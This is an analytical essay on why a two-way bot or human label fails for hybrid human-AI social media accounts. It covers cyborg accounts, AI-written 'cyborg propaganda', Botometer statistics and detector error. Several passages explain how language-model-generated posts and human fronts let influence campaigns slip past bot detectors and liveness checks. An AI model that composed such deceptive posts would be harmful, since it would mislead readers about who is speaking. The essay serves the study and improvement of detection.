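# Why bot-versus-human classification fails for hybrid human-AI accounts and agents

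## What bots, cyborg accounts and hybrid outputs are

Many social media accounts combine human and automated activity. For example, a person might write some posts as they go and schedule others, or a company might have a program publish its news and staff answer the replies. Language models (programs that generate text) can now also write posts that a person publishes as their own. Researchers, platforms and lawmakers have mostly used two labels for such accounts, bot and human.

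Suppose a campaign worker wants a post that will turn readers against a tax bill. A language model drafts it, a colleague reads and approves the draft, and a script publishes it at eight the next morning from the account of a nurse who does not exist. The label "bot" fits the publishing and most of the wording but not the purpose, which is the only part that "human" describes. Neither label tells readers that the nurse is invented, which is probably what they would most want to know.

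A bot is a program, or an account run by software, that acts without a person performing each action. A cyborg account is run by both a person and software, at the same time or in turns. A sockpuppet is a false identity that a person operates by hand. The nurse's account is therefore a cyborg account, and close to a sockpuppet, except that a script does the posting.

The post itself is a hybrid output, meaning a post, message or action to which both a person and an AI model contributed. Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, similarly describe messages that a computational agent modifies, augments or generates on someone's behalf. They distinguish between the size of the machine's contribution (from a corrected spelling to a whole message) and its freedom to act without the sender's supervision. These can vary independently. For example, a model may write an entire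 letter that the sender then checks line by line, while a phone may change one word and send the message without the sender noticing the change.

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it or what they want. It can be run with or without bots. Platforms often use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which Nathaniel Gleicher of Facebook defined in 2018, without mentioning automation, as groups of pages or people who "work together to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing".

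An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take a series of actions towards a goal, such as browsing, posting or buying. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) profiles 30 widely used agents, including chat tools, web browsers and software for companies. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most older social media bots post messages that someone wrote in advance, or copy other users predictably. An agent works out many of its own steps, so its principal may not know beforehand what it will post.

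### What people have called bots

The word had several meanings before social media existed, and it kept them. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, sorted the uses into a typology:

- Crawlers and scrapers download and index web pages, mostly for search engines, and do not talk to anyone.
- Chatbots hold conversations. ELIZA, an early one from the 1960s, played a psychoanalyst with a list of stock phrases.
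- Spambots, in the older security sense, are computers that malware has taken over and that a third party uses to send spam. The name later spread to programs that fill comment sections, and to spam accounts.
- Social bots post and interact on social platforms, often while imitating a human user. Political bots are social bots with a political purpose.
- Sockpuppets and trolls are false profiles with people at the keyboard, like those of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company whose paid staff posted under fabricated names.
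- Cyborgs combine automation with human curation.

Mixing these up leads to mistakes. People writing about social media sometimes open with estimates from security and hosting companies that bots create more than half of all web traffic, but those bots are crawlers and similar programs. Accounts run by people have also been called bots. Press coverage of "Russian bots" after the 2016 US election lumped automated accounts together with ones that people ran by hand, and in one 2017 experiment the researcher personally controlled the accounts he called bots.

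Gorwa and Guilbeault proposed asking how a system works, what it can do, and what people use it for, and did not offer their list as a final classification. Systems can be alike on one of these questions and differ on another. Activists in Latin America have used social bots to mobilise people against corruption, and the same technical design would also serve a foreign government's propaganda, so a rule against the design would affect both uses.

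### How much automation makes a cyborg

Cyborg accounts are the hardest of these to define. *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2010) defines them as "either bot-assisted humans or human-assisted bots", the definition that later researchers most often borrowed. The researchers had in mind ordinary users who set a widget to post headlines from a news feed while they are away and return now and then to chat with friends. Many of the cyborgs they found belonged to companies, where automatic tools sent most of the posts and employees occasionally talked to customers. Chu and colleagues built a classifier around the category, but their definition doesn't specify how much automation makes an account a cyborg.

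Gorwa and Guilbeault objected that nobody had said how much automation turns a human user into a cyborg, or how much human intervention turns a bot into one. They asked whether a person who schedules posts with TweetDeck, then a common tool for managing Twitter accounts, counts as a cyborg. They also asked whether the accounts of news organisations such as the BBC, which may post automatically with occasional human oversight, are bots or cyborgs. During the 2017 UK general election, some people volunteered their real profiles for automated political messages. Low-paid "clickworkers" like and share content on instruction, doing by hand what a bot would do.

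Researchers have no agreed threshold, so they have had to set their own. Chu and colleagues (2010) labelled an account a cyborg if they saw evidence of both human and automatic posting. For *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text* (2015), evaluators read through a user's tweets and counted the account as automated as soon as they noticed any automation. The person with the news widget would therefore have a cyborg account under the 2010 rule and an automated account under the 2015 rule. *Exploring social bots* (2024) still described the threshold as complex to establish. It adopted a definition under which a bot is an account "automated enough" to produce content or interact with others, which leaves open how much automation is enough.

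*Cyborgs for strategic communication on social media* (Ng, Robertson and Carley, 2024) uses bot scores to define a cyborg as an account that a detector classifies as a bot in one period and as a human in another. A bot score is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an account is to be automated, and a score of 0.7 or more counts as a bot. To qualify as a cyborg, an account had to switch between the two classifications at least three times, with large changes in its score. These criteria make the category repeatable, but they miss the many mixed accounts that do not alternate. The invented nurse's account, with the same people and the same script behind every post, might never switch.

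In the newest use of "cyborg", the mixing of human and AI happens outside the account. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a central hub sends AI-written messages, each adapted to the user's own style, to real people who post them under their own verified names. No account needs to automate anything, so a test of whether each poster is human would correctly pass them all. The audience does not learn that the apparently independent opinions share a source. The paper cites investigative reporting on LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes a different comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

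### Five roles in producing a post

A more useful description breaks the work into parts, as the sociologist Erving Goffman did for speech. Goodwin and Goodwin (2004) explain in *Participation* that he divided "the speaker" into an animator, who produces the sound, an author, who chooses the words, and a principal, who is socially responsible for what they mean. When a press secretary reads out a statement, the author may be a speechwriter and the principal a head of state.

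Describing online accounts requires a slightly longer list of roles. *Owning* means controlling the account. *Directing* means setting the aim, and *composing* means producing the words or planning the action. *Approving* means letting the result go out, and *executing* means carrying out the action, for example by publishing the post. A person or software can fill any of these roles, and several people or programs can share one. The table shows who or what fills each role in four typical accounts.

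| Account | Owning | Directing | Composing | Approving | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather bot | Weather service | Weather service, when it sets up the rules | Software, from data and a template | Nobody, for single posts | Software |
| Politician's staffed account | Politician or their office | Politician and senior staff | Staff, perhaps with a model's help | A senior aide | Staff or a scheduling tool |
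| Paid troll using a chatbot | Employer, behind an invented person | Employer | Chatbot, with the troll's edits | Troll | Troll, by hand |
| AI agent with its own profile | The person or company that set it up | Principal sets the goal, agent chooses the steps | Agent | Principal, sometimes or never | Agent |

The executing column is a poor guide to whether an account is deceptive. A troll who pastes in a chatbot's text by hand runs a less automated account than a politician whose office schedules every post, but the troll is much more deceptive. The weather bot is the most automated of the first three and deceives nobody. The agent's row is the least settled because its principal may read every draft or may check it only once a week.

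*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by what is left for the user to do. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who does the planning and asks for help when needed. At the next two levels, the user is a collaborator who shares the work, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice while it leads. An approver steps in only when the agent hits a problem or needs permission for something risky. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The term "consultant" can mislead because *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, uses it for a nearly opposite division of work. On that survey's scale, the consultant is the AI, which helps only when a person calls on it.

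The presence of a human approver is weak evidence that anybody thought about a post. People often describe a system as having a human in the loop when a person must approve what the software does or can stop it. That covers both an editor who rewrites every draft and someone who is only there to switch the software off if needed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open problem how to keep approvers from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals.

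### The echoborg

An echoborg is a person who speaks words supplied by a machine, whereas in most hybrid accounts a person stands behind a machine. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, adapted the idea from psychologist Stanley Milgram's "cyranoid", a person who repeats aloud what someone else says through a hidden earpiece. They replaced the hidden speaker with a chatbot. Gillespie and Corti (2016), in *The Body That Speaks*, discussed the echoborg alongside the remotely operated robot, in which a human speaks through a machine body.

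In one experiment, 41 adults each had a ten-minute conversation with what they believed was another participant, but the replies came from one of three chatbots. A woman sitting opposite spoke the replies aloud to 20 of the adults, while the other 21 read them on a screen. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who read the replies said they felt they had been talking to a computer or robot, compared with 3 of the 20 who had faced the woman.

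Fifteen of the 20, however, suspected that she was acting or giving scripted answers. They had noticed something wrong with the words but attributed it to the person speaking them. The chatbots of the time were poor at conversation, so the awkwardness that made people suspicious would be much rarer today.

The woman's role was to execute, the chatbot's to compose and the researchers' to direct. People also contributed to the composing. A researcher typed the participants' words into the chatbot, paraphrasing long remarks, and one of the three chatbots had human-written answers to questions about its name, job and home town. The label "human" would be accurate for the woman but would describe the conversation poorly.

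### Detection, attribution and accountability

Part of the trouble with "bot" and "human" is that people use the labels to do three separate jobs.

*Detection* means finding out whether software carried out an activity or produced a text, from evidence such as wording, the timing of posts and the app that sent them. The characteristic error is the false positive, in which a detector wrongly flags a human account as automated or a human text as machine-written.

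*Attribution* means establishing which person or organisation is behind an account or operation. It is broader than authorship, which concerns only who wrote a given text. Attribution usually requires other evidence, such as login records. Gorwa and Guilbeault judged it even harder than detecting bots, because a careful operator can fake an internet address and similar traces.

*Accountability* means deciding who answers for what the account did. Data alone cannot settle this, because the decision also depends on rules and on what people owe one another.

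For the weather bot, all three jobs are easy. Software posts, the weather service runs it, and the weather service should fix it when the bot gets a storm warning wrong. The politician's account is nearly as simple. A scheduling tool may have sent the post and an intern may have written it, but the politician is the principal in Goffman's sense and will have to answer for it. For the invented nurse, finishing one job does not finish the others. An investigator who finds the publishing script has completed detection but still does not know which campaign is responsible. After identifying the campaign, the investigator must still work out how much blame falls on the worker who set the aim, the colleague who approved the draft, and their employer.

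Judging an account's conduct by whether it is automated can lead to bad decisions. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe ImpostorBuster, a Twitter bot built to combat antisemitism and hate speech. Twitter removed it and left up the hateful accounts it was pursuing. The company gave no reasons, but the removal appears to have been automatic, perhaps because the bot had exceeded a posting limit after its targets reported it. Some governments have also called dissidents "bots" or "trolls", and Vietnam's government pressed Facebook to take down "false accounts" that had criticised it.

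## The theoretical case against a two-way label

Researchers and platforms still sort accounts into two classes. *MAG-Bot* (2026) compares detectors built on language models with older classifiers, and every system must predict either "bot" or "human". In October 2026, X (formerly Twitter) added a check of whether people run the profiles it suspects (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*).

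The four main arguments against a two-way label concern what the label means, what a detector can infer from an account's activity, how rare fully automated accounts are, and what harm mistakes cause.

### Automation, deception, coordination and harm

The weather bot and the troll illustrate that automation is a poor guide to deception, which means misleading people about who is behind an account or what they want. The combinations in the table show that automation is also a poor guide to coordination (following a plan shared with other accounts) and to harm (leaving people worse off).

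| Account | Automated | Deceptive | Coordinated | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather bot | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bot that reposts everything with a certain hashtag, spam included | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Customer-service chatbot with a human name | Yes | Mildly | No | Rarely |
| Network of fake followers for sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Friends who post together about an environmental vote | No | No | Yes | No |
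| Dissident using an invented name | No | Yes, about identity | No | No |
| Lone swindler typing from a false profile | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Troll farm with paid staff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real people posting a hidden organiser's AI-written messages | No, though software composes | Yes, about the source | Yes | Disputed |

The hashtag bots were once common on Twitter. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) note in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* that spammers could reach these bots' followers by adding the hashtag to unrelated posts. The example of the friends comes from *bot or not* (2020), a blog post in which Twitter objected to calling such citizens "political bots". In *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts*, Overdorf and Schwartz (2020) describe the chatbots as a deception that customers find annoying but accept, and defend pseudonyms as protection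 for religious, ethnic and sexual minorities. The last row is the cyborg propaganda described by Kunst and colleagues, who consider whether such campaigns let ordinary citizens pool their influence or turn them into mouthpieces.

Distinct properties can still be correlated enough for one to predict another. If nine in ten automated accounts on some site were spam, automation would be a good reason to look at an account more closely. It is hard to say how strongly automation predicts harm in general, because researchers have mostly studied harmful bots. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) reviewed the literature, found few papers on harmless bots that imitate people, and could not determine whether such bots were rare or just unstudied.

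The link between automation and deception has probably weakened since then. Kunst and colleagues point out that organisers of fake grassroots campaigns used to have to choose between posting in volume and avoiding detection, because volume meant using templates, and identical posts were easy to spot. A language model can now write thousands of different versions for people to post by hand. A platform that treats automation as a sign of deception therefore needs to keep checking that the two still correlate among its own accounts.

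### Identical traces from different arrangements

Two hypothetical accounts oppose cuts to a town's bus service. The first belongs to a retired teacher, who writes her posts on Sunday evenings and loads them into a scheduling tool. The second belongs to a lobbying firm posing as a retired teacher. A language model writes the posts, nobody at the firm reads them, and the same scheduling tool publishes them.

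Suppose that over a year the two accounts publish the same 600 posts at the same times, with matching profiles and followers. A detector is a rule that turns this record, called a trace, into a label or a score. The same input gives the same output, so a detector that works from the trace alone must treat both accounts alike. If it labels both "human", it is wrong about the firm's account, and if it labels both "bot", it is wrong about the teacher's. Better training data would not help, because the detector's input is identical for both accounts.

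The match doesn't have to be this exact. Write *A* and *B* for two arrangements of control and *t* for the trace. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(*A* | *t*) / P(*B* | *t*) = [P(*t* | *A*) / P(*t* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)].

The last ratio is the odds before anyone looked at the trace. If both arrangements were equally likely to produce the trace, the ratio in the middle is 1 and the odds stay where they were. If it is close to 1, the trace is nearly useless for telling the arrangements apart. (A similar limit applies to telling machine-written text from human text.)

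A detector for scheduled posting could be right about both accounts, because software publishes the posts in each. But it would not distinguish the teacher's account from the firm's, which differ in who owns and directs the account and who composes and approves the posts.

Overdorf and Schwartz make the same point about intentions. A user who sincerely agrees with a fake grassroots campaign and reposts its messages acts just like an account that the campaign's software controls. Control can also change over time. In one of their examples, a person creates a false profile to win an argument and gradually makes it their main account. A hacker then takes it over and adds it to a network of bots for hire, so no single label fits the account's whole posting history.

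They conclude that a correct classifier would need the user's intention as an input, and that this is impossible. This conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody can find out what an account is for, because contracts, payments and internal messages can reveal it. Kunst and colleagues, for example, draw on leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy that describe a system for profiling political targets and generating propaganda. Whether two accounts can be told apart depends on the evidence available. The platform that hosts the two teachers' accounts could compare login records, which the public cannot see.

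Comparing accounts also adds evidence. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) reports that early detectors judged each account separately, and that large coordinated groups are easier to detect than sophisticated single bots. If the firm ran forty invented teachers, their shared timing or arguments might expose them, whereas a single one would probably escape detection.

X now collects another kind of evidence by requiring flagged accounts to complete a test designed to prove that the user is a real person (MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). The test should stop accounts that nobody attends to, but an employee of the lobbying firm could presumably pass it, and the model would go on writing the posts.

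### What a platform learns from a flag

Fully automated accounts are usually a minority, which limits how much can be inferred from a flag even when the detector is good. The illustrative numbers below describe a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5% are automated, 15% are mixed (cyborg accounts) and 80% are manual.

| Type of account | Accounts | Chance of a flag | Flagged accounts | Share of all flags |
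|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 50,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 28% |
| Mixed | 150,000 | 50% | 75,000 | 47% |
| Manual | 800,000 | 5% | 40,000 | 25% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 160,000 | 100% |

A flag raises the chance that an account is fully automated from 5% to 28%, and lowers the chance that a person does everything by hand from 80% to 25%. But a platform that assumed every flagged account was fully automated would be wrong about 72% of them, because a person still does at least part of the work. Only 5,000 of the 840,000 unflagged accounts (0.6%) are fully automated, so the lack of a flag nearly rules out full automation. It doesn't rule out a mix of human and automated activity, because half of all mixed accounts are unflagged.

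This detector's scores depend on how the platform counts mixed accounts. 75% of its flags are correct if they count as bots, and 28% if they count as human. In the second case, the detector classifies 88% of all accounts correctly, while labeling every account human would classify 95% correctly. *MAG-Bot* includes a baseline that labels every account human and so finds no bots.

The meaning of a flag also depends on the mix of accounts. Suppose the platform removes most of its bots, so that 1% of accounts are automated, 15% mixed and 84% manual. The same detector would then flag 126,000 accounts, and only 7% of them would be automated.

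For *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how Twitter users respond to fake news, researchers inspected all 272 accounts that Botometer, a widely used Twitter bot detector, had scored above 0.4. They suspected only 11 of being bots. The rarity of bots may explain part of the gap, and faults in the detector the rest.

Gallwitz and Kreil argue that it is circular to use a detector to count bots. The rule that makes the fewest errors calls an account a bot when

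P(bot) × P(features | bot) > P(human) × P(features | human),

where the features are the account's measured characteristics. Applying the rule requires P(bot), the share of accounts that are bots, and that is the number the researcher wants to find. Moving the threshold amounts to assuming a different share. When they scored the followers of German political parties in 2019, 67% came out as "bots" at a common threshold and 52% at a stricter one.

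If accounts come in only two types, a researcher who knows how often the detector flags bots and how often it flags humans can calculate the share of bots from the total share flagged. With mixed accounts as a third type, the total is no longer enough to determine that share. A platform with no mixed accounts and about 13% automated ones would also produce the 16% flagged in the illustration, as would a platform with no fully automated accounts and about 24% mixed ones.

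### Different decisions and different costs

Platforms and researchers use bot labels to suspend accounts, put notices on them and count them. A mistake has different consequences in each case, so one threshold cannot suit all three uses.

Let *p* be the probability that an account is a bot, *F* the harm of acting against a human by mistake, and *M* the harm of leaving a bot alone. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and doing nothing has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Acting does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If wrongly suspending a person is nine times as bad as leaving a bot up, the platform should suspend only when *p* is above 0.9. If the action is a request for proof, and missing a bot is four times as bad as bothering a person, the threshold drops to 0.2. With these made-up values, the 28% from the illustration would justify asking for proof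 but not suspending the account.

Labelling falls between the two. In November 2026, X was testing automatic tags for posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). A wrong tag does not necessarily lock anyone out, but it may lead readers to dismiss something a person wrote.

The right threshold depends on the research question. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) measured how bots affect people, so it used a conservative threshold to keep humans out of the bot group. Someone studying human opinion might prefer a low threshold that removes as many bots as possible, even if it also removes some people. A researcher estimating the number of bots needs false positives and false negatives to cancel out. *FATe of Bots* (Ng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that academic systems often use 0.5 or 0.7, and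 that researchers sometimes apply different thresholds to the same detector.

Ng and colleagues also looked at what happens to people whom platforms mistake for bots. In May 2024 they searched Reddit forums about Instagram, Facebook and Twitter for the phrase "I'm a bot" and read 60 threads, of which 41 were relevant. Thirty mentioned consequences, and in 17 of those the user had lost access to the account or had trouble logging in. Nine mentioned appeals. Five of these users had no way to appeal, and four had received no answer, one of them after seven months. The threads show how a false positive can harm a user, but they cannot show how often appeals fail, because people who get their accounts back quickly have little reason to post about it. The researchers present the threads only as anecdotes.

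These errors affect some people more than others. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) lists accounts that its classifier tended to get wrong, including those of people who post through connected apps, unusually active users, people who tweet in several languages, and organisations where staff and automatic tools share an account. Ng and colleagues add that people in parts of Southeast Asia and Africa often use social media collectively or to earn money, which can look abnormal to a model trained mostly on Western, English-language accounts. The harm from a missed bot is usually spread across its audience, whereas a false positive harms one user who had no say in the threshold.

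### In defence of the two-way label

A moderator must eventually suspend an account or leave it up, and a yes-or-no rule is quick to apply and easy to explain. It also works well against crude spam. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* that Reddit's automated systems prevent about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. Twitter said in 2020 that it was suspending millions of automated or spammy accounts every month before anyone saw them in a timeline or search. Such accounts tend to be automated, deceptive, coordinated and harmful all at once. They also post in ways that few people do, and hardly anyone misses them once they are gone, so most of the objections above matter little in these cases.

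Bots that don't try to hide are also easy to identify. *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots* (2020) found that searching for "bot" in account names on the software-sharing site GitHub caught about three-quarters of the bots and wrongly flagged about one human in 25. Commenters who mixed human-like and bot-like behaviour were harder to classify, and the human raters had also struggled with them.

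Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that studies based on Botometer had investigated only false positives. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, reply that detection studies have led platforms to remove malicious accounts, and that in other cases the findings largely matched platforms' independent removals. They accept that bot detection is far from solved, but argue that detecting some malicious bots is better than detecting none. This is a good answer to the charge that detection is useless, but a weaker defence of the two-way label, because the platforms removed those accounts for being malicious, and a harmless bot would also be labelled a bot.

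A more promising defence is to replace the label with a graded score. In *Social Bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), some of whom helped develop Botometer, advise against choosing an arbitrary threshold because social bots may mix automatic and manual behaviour. They suggest comparing the distribution of scores between groups of accounts, and repeating the analysis at several thresholds when a yes-or-no answer is unavoidable. A score also lets a platform set one threshold for suspending accounts and another for asking for proof.

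A bot score works only if its users interpret it correctly. Botometer's early scores gave the share of the model's decision trees that classified an account as a bot, but users commonly read them as probabilities. A later version used Bayes' rule to calculate an actual probability, assuming that 15% of accounts are bots. That probability would be too high on a platform where 5% of accounts are bots.

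Even when well calibrated, a score of 0.5 indicates only uncertainty about whether an account is a bot, and Yang and colleagues warn against reading it as "50% bot". An account plainly run half by a person and half by software might get the same score as one the detector has almost no information about. The score also doesn't show which of the five roles software fills. The fourth version of Botometer adds sub-scores for how closely an account resembles different kinds of bot, such as spambots or fake followers, which helps explain a result. But the retired teacher and the lobbying firm would get the same sub-scores too, because their posting histories are identical.

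## Tests of detectors that classify accounts

Researchers have tested detectors on real accounts since about 2010, mostly on Twitter. Few of these tests gave mixed accounts their own category, and the best-documented ones used accounts from before language models could write a convincing post.

### How an account detector works

Developers first choose the features to describe each account. *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, which presents the framework behind Botometer, used more than a thousand, covering an account's friends, the content and sentiment of its tweets, its network and the timing of its activity. The posting app is another common feature because Twitter used to show it under each tweet.

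Timing is a good example of how a feature can pick up automation. Chu and colleagues measured the irregularity of the gaps between an account's tweets using entropy. If the gaps fall into bands by length, and *pᵢ* is the share of gaps in band *i*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

An account that always waits exactly an hour between tweets has an entropy of 0, and one whose gaps spread evenly over eight bands has an entropy of 3 bits. This version ignores the order of the gaps, so an account that alternated between short and long gaps would look somewhat irregular even though the next gap would be predictable. Chu and colleagues therefore used conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next gap is given the previous ones, and corrected it for short records. They applied it only to accounts with more than 100 tweets.

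Developers also need accounts already labeled as bot or human. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, explain that for most datasets, the researchers or hired workers looked at each account and decided whether it was a bot. Other datasets relied on shortcuts, such as treating celebrities' accounts as human. A learning algorithm then searches for the combination of features that best reproduces the labels and uses it to score new accounts.

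Whether a detector labels an account a bot depends on the cut-off score. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, mention two studies that used Botometer with cut-offs of 0.43 and 0.76. An account with a score of 0.6 would be labelled a bot in the first study and a human in the second.

Researchers test a detector by comparing its output with the labels of accounts that it did not train on. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and *recall* is the share of bots that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). All three depend on the cut-off, the score above which the detector flags an account. The AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the cut-off, is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly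 chosen human. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Early tests with mixed accounts

In autumn 2009, Chu and colleagues collected 512,407 Twitter accounts, most of them by working outwards from five randomly chosen users. They labelled 1,000 humans, 1,000 bots and 1,000 cyborgs by hand for training, and the same number of each for testing, usually after reading at least 60 tweets per account. They treated original and specific remarks as evidence of a person, and spam, duplicate posts and automatic news updates as evidence of a bot.

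Their classifier combined the timing measure with a spam filter for the text, the number of links per tweet and the posting software. Bots averaged 97 links per 100 tweets and humans 29. About 87% of the bots' tweets came from automatic tools, while about 70% of the humans' tweets came from the website or a phone. For each account the classifier calculated three weighted sums of the features, one per class, and chose the class with the highest sum. The table shows its results on the test accounts.

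| Label given by hand | Classified as human | Classified as cyborg | Classified as bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 949 | 51 | 0 |
| Cyborg | 98 | 828 | 74 |
| Bot | 0 | 63 | 937 |

The classifier never labeled a human as a bot or a bot as a human. Every error involved the cyborg class, and the classifier labeled about one in six cyborgs as human or bot.

The test was easier than real use would be. The raters discarded accounts that they found hard to classify, had too few tweets or were not in English. They also looked at links and posting software when they chose the labels, so the classifier used much of the same evidence as they did. They would have labelled a cyborg that showed no sign of automation as human, and the test would have counted the classifier as correct if it did the same.

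The classifier labelled 48.7% of accounts in the whole collection human, 37.5% cyborg and 13.8% bot. If the error rates in the table held for the whole collection, correcting for them gives true shares of about 47% human, 42% cyborg and 11% bot. A detector with only two outputs would not allow this correction.

The same team published a revised classifier in *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (2012). They used about 2,000 labelled accounts per class and replaced the weighted sums with a random forest, a method in which many decision trees vote. Overall accuracy rose from 90.5% to 96.0%. Cyborgs were still the hardest class to identify, at about 92%. Accuracy was 83% with timing alone and 89% without links and posting software.

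The team expected the software used to post to remain a reliable sign, because posting through Twitter's website required a person to log in and type. That assumption is no longer safe, because an AI agent that operates a web browser can do the same.

Automatic classification did much worse in a later test on political accounts. Ng, Robertson and Carley cite work by Castillo and colleagues (2019) on the 2017 Chilean presidential election, in which it was right only about 60% of the time. Half of the test accounts were bots, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The models had reached about 83% accuracy in training, on accounts labelled by Botometer, but were far less accurate on accounts labelled by hand.

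Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots: Human-Like by Means of Human Control?*, built the accounts they tested, so they did not need raters. Software handled the routine activity of 30 Twitter accounts, and people wrote the posts. BotOrNot, as Botometer was then called, gave the 27 accounts that stayed active scores between 0.37 and 0.60, so it did not clearly identify any of them. Their average score of 0.48 was significantly higher than that of ordinary accounts, but only someone who already knew which accounts belonged together could have made that comparison.

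### Finding cyborgs by their changing labels

Ng, Robertson and Carley looked for accounts whose classification by a detector kept changing, instead of using hand-labelled cyborgs. They collected English tweets with hashtags about the coronavirus pandemic and the 2020 US election, in six separate months for each topic. They kept only the accounts present in all six months, which left 2.25 million in the coronavirus data and 0.93 million in the election data.

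They ran a detector called BotHunter on each account's tweets one day at a time, with a cut-off of 0.70. They classified an account as a cyborg if its label flipped at least three times and its score changed by an average of at least 0.10 per flip. They found 357,031 cyborgs in the coronavirus data (15.85%) and 199,674 in the election data (21.36%).

The paper sometimes gives the rule as at least three flips and sometimes as more than three. A short summary by Ng, *Cyborgs for Strategic Communications on Social Media*, has the same inconsistency. The reported shares fit the stricter rule. In the coronavirus data, 84.14% of accounts had three flips or fewer, which leaves 15.86% with more than three. Including accounts with exactly three flips would raise the shares to about 24% and 30%. The close match between 15.86% and the reported share also suggests that the condition on the size of the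 score change excluded almost no accounts. It is unclear whether the flips had to occur within one month or over the whole collection.

A year later, two of the researchers sorted a sample of about 1% of the cyborgs by hand. They report that 36% were activists, 27% were well-known people such as politicians and celebrities, 12% fell into other categories, and Twitter had suspended the rest. In a separate comparison in the paper, about half of the cyborgs had been suspended. One account belonged to a former Labour parliamentary candidate in Britain, who retweeted information about government policy and also wrote about preparing vegetables and watching *Die Hard*.

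That account shows why a changing label is ambiguous. A script may have done the retweeting, or the candidate may have done it herself between other posts. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that social media managers retweeting by hand may have produced some of the bot-like phases. The method therefore finds accounts whose classification changes over time. Some of them will be cyborgs in the usual sense, but others may involve no automation at all.

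### How many flips would noise produce?

The researchers set their thresholds at the 75th percentile of their own data. At most a quarter of accounts can lie above that percentile, and the share is usually somewhat smaller because flips come in whole numbers. A result of 16% or 21% is therefore weak evidence of how common cyborgs are. Data from a site with no automation could give a similar figure if the researchers chose the threshold the same way. Keeping the threshold at three for new data would avoid this problem.

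Detector errors are a second possible source of flips. Suppose that an account never changes, and that the detector gets it wrong on 5% of days, independently from one day to the next. Two consecutive labels differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.

An account that posts on ten days in each of the six months has 60 daily readings, which form 59 consecutive pairs. The expected number of flips is 59 × 0.095, or about 5.6, and about 78% of such accounts would flip more than three times. With the same number of readings, even an error rate of 1.25% would put 16% of unchanging accounts over that threshold, and a rate of 1.5% would put 21% over it.

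This doesn't mean that random error produced all the cyborgs in the study. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and accounts differ in how often they post. The simple model also predicts that only about 1% of accounts would flip exactly three times. An odd number of flips means that the first and last labels differ, which for an unchanging account requires an error on exactly one of those two days. The actual figure was between 8% and 9% in both datasets, so something more lasting than random error must have moved many of the scores. It might have been a change in who was running the account, or just in what the person was posting about.

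In their supplement, Ng and colleagues say they ignored accounts with only one or two flips. They also argue that few accounts flip many times and that classifier errors should balance out over such a large dataset. Excluding accounts with few flips does remove some noise. But the errors don't balance out for accounts that never change, because errors can only add flips to them. Collecting more such accounts would make the estimated share more precise but not more accurate.

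They also found that cyborgs flipped from bot to human about as often as from human to bot (3.59 and 3.61 times on average in the coronavirus data), and took this as support for their definition. However, the two numbers have to be nearly equal, because an account that has flipped from human to bot must flip back before it can do so again. Each account's two counts therefore differ by at most one.

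A better check would be to run the method on accounts known to have stayed under the same control and count how many it labels as cyborgs.

### False positives and unstable scores

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already tested Botometer in a similar way. They requested scores every day from 3 March to 2 June 2019 and got usable scores for 4,134 accounts. Most of these were easy cases. The bots included 928 that mostly identified themselves as bots in their profiles, plus 27 in German, and the humans included 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The rest came from a dataset that Botometer's makers had labelled and used for training. The table shows how many accounts had scores on both sides of a 0.76 cut-off during the three months.

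| Accounts | Share that crossed the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Openly declared bots | 27.2% |
| German-language bots | 22.2% |
| Bots in the Botometer makers' dataset | 13.9% |
| German members of parliament | 7.4% |
| Humans in the Botometer makers' dataset | 3.1% |
| Members of the US Congress | 0.6% |

More than a quarter of the declared bots would have changed category depending on the day, though they presumably remained bots throughout. This is evidence that labels can flip without any change in who or what runs the account. This result doesn't directly measure the error in the cyborg study, which used a different detector and required several flips.

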